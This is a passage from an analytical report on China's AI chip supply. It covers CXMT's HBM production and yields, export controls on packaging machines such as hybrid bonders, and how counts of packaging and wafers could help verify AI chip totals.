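Tongfu also helps CXMT, China's largest memory maker, with HBM packaging. CXMT began in 2016 with money from Hefei's city government. It later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda and from companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. It is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that is also used to build HBM.

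CXMT had given Huawei HBM3 samples by October 2025, when analysts put the company three to four years behind the leaders, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. SK Hynix started selling HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in 2024, and all three leading makers have since moved to HBM4.

Reports disagree about whether CXMT has moved from samples to production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* describes a plan to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, which relays a Korean newspaper, adds that stacks of twelve dies will follow in 2027. According to another Korean report, relayed in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and mass production in 2026 was unlikely.

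The most detailed account, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), falls between these. Wang, Xie and Patel believe that CXMT is making some HBM3 but struggling to supply eight-die stacks reliably, and that twelve-die stacks are harder still. They think it may skip ahead to HBM3E because customers will want more competitive memory by 2027.

They model CXMT's yield in two parts. About 35 per cent of the memory dies work, and 70 per cent of the stacks built from good dies work, so the overall yield is about 25 per cent. Suppose a wafer has room for 500 of these dies:

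- 500 × 0.35 = 175 good dies
- 175 ÷ 8 = about 22 stacks
- 22 × 0.70 = about 15 working stacks

If each die holds 16 gigabits, a stack of eight holds 16 gigabytes, and a processor with 96 gigabytes of memory needs six stacks. One wafer would then supply enough memory for two or three processors.

In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses more at the wafer stage than in stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking alone would raise the overall yield only from 25 to 35 per cent. If 87 per cent of the dies worked, as is typical of a mature process of this generation, the overall yield would rise to about 61 per cent even with no improvement in stacking.

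CXMT also has a commercial reason to make less HBM. Ordinary memory is so scarce that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 per cent in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary memory provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing, which is meant to raise 29.5 billion yuan. CXMT may have left one out to avoid drawing Washington's attention, but Wang and colleagues, too, expect it to expand HBM production mainly because the government wants it to.

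They estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 of about 350,000 by the end of 2026, then to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Newsquawk's report that CXMT is converting about 20 per cent of its output to HBM would imply 70,000 in 2026, more than twice their estimate. The lower estimate is more believable, since 99 per cent of CXMT's revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory.

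### How many processors can China complete?

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks to prepare for the memory controls of December 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 10 million would be enough for 1.25 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range of 1 million to 2 million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Some foreign HBM has also reached China since the controls began, but the amount is not publicly known.

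Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Processor | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or diverted |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Diverted foreign HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the processors have Chinese HBM. Together, these 240,000 processors have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s, roughly 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. But China can also make the slower memory in the 950PR. If we count both kinds, two-thirds of the Ascends have Chinese memory, and these provide about 57 per cent of the Ascends' total computing power. So Huawei could keep making many processors without foreign memory, as long as it could use most of them for reading prompts and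 other work that needs little bandwidth.

The figure for Chinese HBM is low partly because of timing. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, so most of CXMT's new capacity in 2026 will reach customers in 2027. At 30,000 wafers a month and the yields above, CXMT could supply enough HBM for about 75,000 processors a month. Huawei would have to share that supply with designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

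The longer forecasts are much less certain. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share would be 3.2 per cent. In an optimistic case, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year, which would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

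### Which limit is tightest?

On the best estimates for 2026, the order is roughly this:

| Limit | Evidence for 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. HBM | Chinese HBM for only 240,000 of 1.5 million Ascends | Supply grows quickly from 2027 |
| 2. Yield | About 25 per cent for HBM3, and 35 per cent for the 950's compute dies | Improves with practice |
| 3. Advanced wafers | The 950s need fewer than 5,000 of SMIC's 60,000 a month | Hard to improve without EUV |
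| 4. Packaging | About 3,100 wafers a month for Ascends with HBM | Large plants due by about 2028 |

Yield ranks second because it accounts for much of the memory shortage and could also make SMIC's dies scarce. It is not entirely separate from the other limits, since it determines how much a company gets from its wafers. If SMIC's defect rate were twice the 0.26 per square centimetre assumed earlier, only about an eighth of the 950's dies would be free of defects, and Huawei would need about 10,000 wafers a month. SMIC could in theory still supply them, but only by taking capacity from phone chips.

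The ranking of wafers above packaging is less certain than HBM's place at the top. China currently seems to have more spare capacity in wafers than in packaging, at least if SMIC's lines are as large as SemiAnalysis forecast. Packaging still ranks last because China can expand it with money and a few years of construction, while SMIC can't buy EUV machines.

Some analysts rank packaging much higher among the constraints on China's AI chip supply. Li (2026) argues in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that the bottleneck is shifting to advanced packaging and testing. Wilcox cites a March 2026 Chinese securities report that concluded packaging and testing would set the upper limit on the supply of computing power. Brokers have an interest in promoting a growing industry, and JCET's shares rose 147 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the claim could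 still be right, because the revenue-based estimate above suggests that SJ has little spare capacity.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Li includes HBM among the causes of the packaging shortage, and stacking memory dies is packaging work. By that definition, some of what Epoch AI counts as a memory shortage is also a packaging shortage. But CXMT loses most of its HBM before stacking begins, so new plants at JCET or SJ would do little to increase the HBM supply.

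SJ's flat revenue from multi-die packaging also fits a memory shortage better than a shortage of capacity at SJ. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 750,000 with HBM in 2026. If the 950PR uses a simpler package, demand for interposers would hardly have changed, which would fit the flat revenue. This is only circumstantial evidence, because SJ does not name its main customer and a lack of substrates could have had the same effect.

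By 2028, Chinese HBM should be less scarce and JCET and SJ should have their new plants running, so Huawei's output will probably depend more on the number and quality of SMIC's dies.

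## Should packaging equipment be controlled, and would the controls hold?

JCET and SJ Semiconductor need packaging machines for their new plants, and CXMT needs them for its memory lines. Many of the best machines still come from the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Governments there can refuse to license further sales, although they can't take back what Chinese engineers already know.

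### What the machines do

Making a stack of HBM takes most of the important packaging machines. An etcher cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes in each die on a memory wafer, and a plating tool fills them with copper to form the through-silicon vias. A polisher flattens the surface, a grinder thins the wafer from the back until the copper shows, and a saw cuts out the dies. A thermo-compression bonder then stacks the dies, pressing each onto the one below and heating the solder bumps between them. Interposer makers use similar etching, plating and polishing tools.

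Hybrid bonding needs more precise machines because there is no solder to even out small errors. Some press two whole wafers together, while others place single dies on a wafer, which is slower but lets the manufacturer use only dies that have passed a test.

| Machine | What it does | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Via etcher | Cuts the holes for through-silicon vias | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US) |
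| Plating tool | Fills the holes with copper | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US) |
| Polisher | Flattens wafers before bonding | Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) |
| Grinder and saw | Thins wafers and cuts out dies | Disco (Japan) |
| Thermo-compression bonder | Joins dies with solder, heat and pressure | Hanmi (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore) |
| Hybrid bonder for single dies | Places dies copper to copper | Besi (Netherlands) |
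| Hybrid bonder for whole wafers | Joins two wafers copper to copper | EV Group (Austria), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection tool | Finds cracks, gaps and misplaced dies | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) |

A memory maker with poor yields needs hybrid bonders that place single dies rather than join whole wafers, and Besi has few rivals in that market. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that Huawei, for example, will present a research design for a memory stack made from five bonded wafers at a conference in February 2027. The stack has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. If four of the five layers are memory, and their die yield is the 35 per cent that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT, all four would work in only 1.5 per cent of stacks (0.35⁴). At a mature yield of 87 per cent, all four would work in 57 per cent of stacks.

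### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new equipment controls in the same rule that restricted HBM, and gave exporters until the end of December 2024 to comply. For packaging, the main addition was equipment for making through-silicon vias, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Exporters need a licence to sell the advanced versions to anyone in China. BIS tried to leave older versions on sale because manufacturers of ordinary chips also use them.

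BIS controls a much longer list of tools, including many inspection tools, only for certain buyers or uses. CSIS calls these tools "node-agnostic" because factories use them for both old and new chips. Bonders, grinders and most polishers don't appear to need a licence for every Chinese customer. SJ needs one anyway because it is on the Entity List, but JCET and Tongfu can probably still buy them.

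Memory factories face a stricter rule. In January 2025 BIS extended its definition of advanced memory to any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which includes HBM. A Chinese factory that makes such dies can't get any American equipment without a licence. But BIS exempts assembly, testing and packaging if they don't change the chip's technology level. CXMT may therefore be able to make the dies itself and have a separate plant stack them with imported bonders. Tongfu already helps CXMT package HBM.

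Most bonders come from outside the United States, so BIS's reach over foreign companies matters. The 2024 rule can cover any chipmaking machine that contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly all do in practice. One version of the rule applies to advanced tools going anywhere in China, and a broader one applies to named companies. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counted 16 of these companies at first, including SMIC subsidiaries and factories linked to Huawei.

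BIS exempts exports from 33 countries that it expects to impose equivalent controls. Japan, the Netherlands and Austria are among them, but South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel are not. If BIS added bonders to its control list, the rule would apply directly to Hanmi in South Korea. To control exports by Besi and EV Group, BIS would have to either persuade the Dutch and Austrian governments to impose their own controls or withdraw those countries' exemptions. CSIS says that the exemption does not cover sales from outside a company's home country, and Besi assembles many of its machines in Malaysia.

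The allies' controls mostly cover wafer-making equipment, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands seems to restrict bonders. Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, mainly for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch government controls EUV machines, the more advanced DUV machines, and some deposition and measuring tools.

Since 2024, Washington has tightened its equipment controls mainly by naming buyers:

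- In August 2025 the Commerce Department told Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel that they would need licences to install American tools in Chinese factories. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they could keep existing lines running but not expand or upgrade them.
- In April 2026 it ordered American toolmakers to stop selling to several plants of Hua Hong, a large Chinese foundry, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026).

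Neither step singled out packaging. The MATCH Act, proposed in Congress, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American controls on the most important tools, but the debate has mostly concerned lithography.

### What controls on bonders could achieve

HBM provides the best argument for controlling bonders, because a small drop in bonder reliability greatly reduces output. Wang and colleagues estimate a 70 per cent yield for the stacks CXMT builds from good dies. If all the losses come from bonding, each of the eight bonds in a stack succeeds about 95.6 per cent of the time, since 0.956⁸ is 0.70.

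With worse machines, that rate might fall to 91.7 per cent, and only half of the stacks would work. CXMT's expected 30,000 HBM wafers a month would then supply about 55,000 processors instead of 75,000. At the same lower rate, only 35 per cent of taller, twelve-die stacks would work.

Supporters of early action also have a good point about timing, because a control could take effect before Chinese memory makers had bought many hybrid bonders. According to 王, SK Hynix said in August that existing methods are adequate for HBM4 and that it expects large-scale use of hybrid bonding with HBM4E or HBM5. Chinese companies are still working on HBM3. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that none of them was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei ships HBM from a supplier it has not named. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate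 of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM this year looks too high. Either way, Chinese memory makers probably won't need hybrid bonders in large numbers for several years.

It is probably too late to do the same with thermo-compression bonders. At the yields above, CXMT's 30,000 wafers would provide about 5.2 million good dies to stack each month. If one machine places 200 to 1,000 dies an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, CXMT would need 9 to 44 machines. These speeds are illustrative, but a memory maker could easily have bought that many already. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the 2024 controls. A ban on spare parts and servicing would hurt these companies more than a ban on new machines.

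### The case against wider controls

Many of these machines also make products with no connection to AI. Nearly every chip factory has polishers, and Sony has used hybrid bonding in phone camera sensors since 2016. Each control would need a technical threshold that separates AI chips from the rest. Such a threshold is hard to set for a grinder, which does the same job for a phone chip as for HBM. It is easier to set for a hybrid bonder that places single dies, because makers of cheap chips seldom need its accuracy, and its low speed would add too much to the cost of each chip.

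Buyers can also lie about what a general-purpose machine is for. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to obtain American equipment. A packaging plant that works for both phone makers and Huawei would not need a shell company, because it could say the machine was for phone chips.

The most common objection is that controls give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to local tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects controls to push Chinese factories into developing tools with domestic suppliers, which can reinvest the extra revenue. The domestically made share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). For etching and deposition equipment, the share was above 40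 per cent.

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory (the kind that keeps data without power), shows how this happens. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022 and restricted the tools it needed for its best products. According to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026), YMTC then turned to Chinese toolmakers, which had lacked a customer willing to try their machines in volume production. Its chips have since gone from 232 layers of memory cells to 267. Samsung and SK Hynix have begun testing Chinese tools, so American suppliers could lose sales outside China too.

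These figures don't show how much of the switch the controls caused. Beijing has an unwritten rule that new factories must buy at least half their equipment in China, and YMTC's newest plant meets it, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. Chinese toolmakers have also developed hybrid bonders while foreign ones seem to have remained on sale. The toolmakers may have expected a ban, but Chinese companies may not keep buying from Besi even if governments don't restrict its sales.

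### Designing out and designing around

William Reinsch, who wrote the CSIS packaging study with Whitney and Schleich, distinguishes two responses to controls in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*. A company can "design out" American technology by finding another supplier for the same thing, or it can design around it with a different method. In packaging, the study found mostly designing around, and Reinsch gives three examples:

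- Huawei began exploring stacked chips in 2022.
- YMTC makes memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and joins them by hybrid bonding, a design it calls Xtacking.
- The Jasminer X4, a chip for mining cryptocurrency, has memory bonded directly to logic.

Only the Huawei example is good evidence that controls caused the change. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and needed an alternative. But YMTC had Xtacking in volume production in 2019, three years before the United States listed the company, and Jasminer launched the X4 before the controls of October 2022. Both companies had commercial reasons to use hybrid bonding.

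Newer cases fit Reinsch's argument better. Wei Shaojun, who proposed joining 14 nm logic to older memory, now heads Dongfang Suanxin, a start-up trying to get around the controls with 3D stacking, according to *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026). CXMT is turning to custom stacked memory because it can't get the tools for HBM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). Neither company has shown that its product can compete with HBM.

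Reinsch concludes that the controls slowed China in the short term but may harm the United States more in the long term, since toolmakers that lose Chinese sales have less to spend on research. This worry is reasonable for etchers and inspection tools, which American companies sell to China in large numbers. It matters less for hybrid bonders, because their main buyers are outside China and the American financial interest in them is small, mostly Applied Materials' stake of about 9 per cent in Besi.

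### How good are the Chinese machines?

A manufacturer tests a new machine in stages before relying on it. It first runs test wafers, then small batches of a real product, and orders more machines only if the yield stays high enough for months. Trade show announcements usually come near the start of this process.

Naura, China's largest chip equipment maker, presented a hybrid bonder in Shanghai in March 2026, as TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) noted. AMEC, known for its etchers, is working on plasma dicing, which separates dies by etching between them. This leaves fewer particles than sawing, and a single particle can ruin a hybrid bond. In September, much of this new packaging equipment was still in early validation, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China’s Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Korean report. The summary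 gives no yields or repeat orders, so neither machine is yet a proven replacement for a foreign one.

AMEC's older products are much further along. The company has developed 26 kinds of plasma etcher, and by June 2026 factories had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers, the sealed compartments in which a tool treats wafers, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Cutting vias is demanding but familiar work for an etcher. This means BIS put its main packaging control on a type of machine that China was already fairly good at making.

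Chinese companies also know a lot about bonding whole wafers. YMTC has done it in volume for seven years and was exploring a partnership with CXMT on HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*. Huawei's July 2026 paper on stacked phone chips lists the method among its keywords, as translated by ZeR0 (2026) in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*. Placing single dies is a separate skill, and there is little evidence that any Chinese company does it in volume.

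### Controls from Beijing and Taipei

China is moving to control bonding technology itself. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their list of restricted and prohibited exports. The draft would restrict design technology for 3D flash memory and for AI chips with side-by-side or stacked dies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

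China's draft rule would require companies to get a licence to export memory designs that use wafer bonding, reach data speeds of 1.5 gigabits a second or store at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját*, 2026). The rule would also cover DRAM, according to Downing's *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (2026). A ministry spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are exempt (华尔街见闻, *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*, 2026).

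Samsung and SK Hynix have the most to lose. According to Radar Digital's *SK Hynix and Samsung license YMTC technology, says Nikkei* (2026), both have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's hybrid bonding patents for flash memory with more than 400 layers, though neither has confirmed the terms. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but its temporary rules already apply. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, and this requirement covers deals they have begun but not finished.

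Beijing could use such licences to retaliate if Seoul joined a ban on bonders, but its leverage is limited. Patents are public documents, so Samsung would mainly lose legal protection, not know-how. Xinhua reports that the draft also offers automatic licences for some activities, including having chips made abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. Beijing evidently does not want to cut off Chinese designers who still depend on foreign foundries.

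Taiwan is moving closer to the American rules. In June 2026, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime there, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). In October, according to Nieuws.nl's *Taiwan beperkt export AI-chips naar China* (2026), economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods. The plan includes prison terms of up to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

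*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry intends to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington. The plans cover finished goods, not packaging machines. They would still matter for packaging because most AI processors are finished in Taiwan, and under the aligned rules local prosecutors could act against a smuggler without waiting for Washington.

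### Which machines are worth controlling?

The table applies the four tests for a chokepoint to each group of machines. The judgements are rough, especially the estimates of how long Chinese companies would need to copy a machine.

| Machine | Few suppliers? | No close substitute? | Slow to replicate? | Within governments' reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via etcher | Fairly few | Yes | No, AMEC is close | Yes, mainly the US |
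| Plating tool and polisher | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Grinder and saw | Yes | Mostly | Uncertain | Yes, through Japan |
| Thermo-compression bonder | No | Partly | Uncertain | Yes, the US can act alone |
| Hybrid bonder for single dies | Yes | Not before HBM4E or HBM5 | Probably, by some years | Only with the Netherlands |
| Hybrid bonder for whole wafers | Fairly few | Yes, for stacked flash | No, YMTC has the experience | Through Austria and Japan |
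| Inspection tool | Fairly few | Partly | Probably | Yes, the US and Israel |

No machine passes all four tests today. The hybrid bonder for single dies comes closest, and it may pass once memory makers can no longer build the best HBM with solder, though it could still fail if more suppliers appear. DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that LG had joined Samsung and Hanwha in developing hybrid bonders, so by the end of the decade any agreement would have to include South Korea.

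A narrow control on these bonders, their spare parts and servicing looks worthwhile if the Dutch government will adopt it. Besi would lose few sales now, and hardly any ordinary chips would be affected. Broad controls on grinders, polishers and plating tools would harm ordinary production much more and would give Naura and its competitors more customers. But even a perfect ban on bonders would not reduce CXMT's biggest loss, the two-thirds of its HBM dies that fail before stacking.

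## Can packaging output be used to count AI chips?

Governments could get information from packaging plants even if they never restrict another machine. Nearly all leading AI processors pass through one, and each leaves as a single package, so the number of packages roughly equals the number of processors.

Investigators need to know how many AI chips exist to work out how many are missing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how governments could enforce an international limit on AI development. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI has traced to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

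The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of it to China, fewer than the 1.25 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei alone made in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3.

### Where to count

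Searching for data centres works only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. In one test they cite, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that developers will probably learn to train one model across many separate sites. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

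The shares in the table are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together.

| What to count | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3 to 5 nm) | about 10% | Most become phone and computer chips |
| HBM | about 90% by value | Buyers can store it, and processors use different amounts |
| CoWoS packages | about 87% of capacity | Package sizes vary, and some AI chips don't use CoWoS |
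| Shipments | – | Most designers publish revenue but not units |
| Data centres | – | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

Wafer counts are the least precise guide to AI chip output. Epoch AI's figures imply that foundries made about 3.8 million wafers in these nodes in 2025. Misjudging the share used for AI by one percentage point would put the estimate off by 38,000 wafers, enough for about half a million B200s. The number of compute dies per processor also varies, from one in the H100 to eight in AMD's MI455X. Wafer counts are becoming more useful as AI's share of capacity grows. TrendForce expects AI to take 36 per cent of 3 nm capacity in 2026, up from 5 per cent in 2025, but most of that capacity would still go to other products.

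HBM output tracks AI chip output much more closely, because few other products need HBM. An observer has to allow for the number of stacks in each processor, which ranges from five in the H100 to twelve in the MI455X. Buyers can also stockpile HBM, as Chinese companies did before the December 2024 controls.

Finished packages can be counted directly. A count at the packaging plant also includes processors that the designer has not sold yet. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, none of which would have appeared in its sales.

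### From wafers to processors

Outsiders can work out a maximum by combining the supply-chain estimates of TSMC's capacity with the size of each package. The B200 is a convenient example because engineers have taken one apart for TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Notebookcheck gives the size of the interposer as 3.3 times the print limit. At 830 square millimetres per print limit, the value used in TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging* (2026), that is about 2,740 square millimetres. The calculation then has four steps:

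- **Area.** A 300 mm wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres, and 70,700 ÷ 2,740 = 25.8.
- **Edge loss.** Rectangles don't fill a circle. If the interposers are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, 17 fit, in rows of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2.
- **Yield.** If 98 per cent of packages work, a wafer provides 17 × 0.98 = 16.7 processors.
- **Capacity.** At the estimated 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, TSMC could package 16.7 × 130,000, or about 2.2 million B200s a month.

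This figure is an upper bound because it assumes TSMC makes only B200s and never has an idle line. It is also only as reliable as the capacity estimate. A plant making smaller packages could finish more of them, though each would usually do less computing.

The newer Rubin has a larger interposer, but sources disagree about its size. Notebookcheck reported four times the print limit before the processor went on sale, while TrendForce reported 5.5 times in April 2026.

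| | B200 | Rubin at 4 print limits | Rubin at 5.5 print limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer area | 2,740 mm² | 3,320 mm² | 4,565 mm² |
| Square interposers that fit on a wafer | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Working packages per wafer at 98% yield | 16.7 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| Upper bound per month | 2.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.3 million |

The square layout overstates how many packages fit on a wafer. TrendForce reports that a wafer holds seven packages of 5.5 times the print limit, and sometimes as few as four. At seven per wafer, the maximum for Rubin falls to about 900,000 a month. The 98 per cent yield is more certain, because TrendForce also reports it for packages of this size.

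### Why published estimates are lower

If TSMC's capacity averages 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, midway between the estimates for the start and end of the year, it will total 1.2 million wafers. Nvidia's share of about 60 per cent would be enough for 12 million B200s, twice the 5.9 million processors that Epoch AI expects it to make.

Larger interposers seem to explain most of the gap. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use 595,000 wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins. That is about nine chips per wafer. If the other 3 million are Blackwells at 16.7 per wafer, they need 180,000 wafers. At seven per wafer before yield losses, the Rubins need another 350,000. That leaves 65,000 wafers for other products, such as Nvidia's Vera central processor.

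If Rubin's interposer were only four print limits in area, about 240,000 wafers would be left over, which seems too many. The forecast fits the larger size better. But two dies and eight memory stacks of the present size would cover little more than half of the larger interposer, so the question is still open.

Timing explains a smaller part. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a processor is sold. Because capacity is growing quickly, processors sold in 2026 used about a tenth less capacity than the calendar-year total suggests.

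Some capacity also goes to smaller designers or stays idle. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25 but only 83 to 86 per cent during the rest of 2025, a drop it attributes to TSMC's expansion. HBM then became the tighter limit, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four were using 97 per cent of it. An observer should therefore calculate the maximum number of chips from both HBM and packaging, and use the lower figure.

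Finally, the inputs are uncertain. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, cites a UBS estimate of 678,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026, 14 per cent above Morgan Stanley's. Epoch AI's own figure for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, well below the 130,000 used here.

The number of processors per wafer will also change. The largest package that TSMC (2026) plans for 2028 will hold about ten large compute dies, as much computing silicon as five B200s. TSMC is preparing to use rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TrendForce, citing the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, reports that for interposers eight times the print limit in area, a wafer holds four and a 600 mm square panel holds 49. Counting such a panel as a wafer would miss more than nine-tenths of its output. TrendForce puts the usable share of a panel at about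 87 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a wafer.

### How much could go unnoticed?

Estimates of AI chip output are good enough to show national totals and trends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and most of its 90 per cent intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's wafer estimates are close to those of other analysts. It estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 52,000. Analysts may rely on the same industry contacts, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

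Finding a single hidden cluster requires far more precision. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The larger figure equals about 44,000 B200s, which would take 2,600 CoWoS wafers, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly 644,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025. But Epoch AI can't attribute 13 per cent of that year's capacity to the four designers, and those 84,000 wafers would be enough for 1.4 million B200s. Most of that capacity probably went to other designers or was never used, but an outsider can't confirm that.

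Larger movements are visible in the supply figures. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only about two-thirds of the HBM supply, leaving about $2.65 billion of it unexplained. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December alone, and Epoch AI values these at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The unexplained share fell from 36 to 15 per cent in the next quarter, after the American controls began. Epoch AI already knew about the stockpiling from news reports, so this tested the method against a known answer, but it suggests that an observer could notice a diversion of millions of stacks.

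### What CoWoS figures leave out

TSMC's capacity cannot be used to count processors packaged in China. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI suggests that the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon are easier to count because its annual report gives the number it sold in 2025, 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts small chips for other devices and estimates that about 110,000 were AI processors.

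Some AI processors use neither HBM nor an interposer. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung makes the Groq 3, which keeps its data in fast memory on the die. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX, which processes prompts, to use the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it has 60 per cent of Rubin's speed in dense 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, half of the company's expected output in 2026, probably belongs in this group too. If governments relied on CoWoS or HBM counts to enforce a limit, designers would have another reason to make such chips.

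Other packaging companies add to the uncertainty. Intel's EMIB connects chips with bridges instead of an interposer, so an observer can't estimate output by dividing wafer area by interposer area. They would have to count Intel's finished packages or the substrates it buys. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel is testing the newest version of EMIB on packages whose compute silicon totals 4.5 times the print limit, and that it aims to certify this version by the end of 2026.

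### Which records would make the count verifiable?

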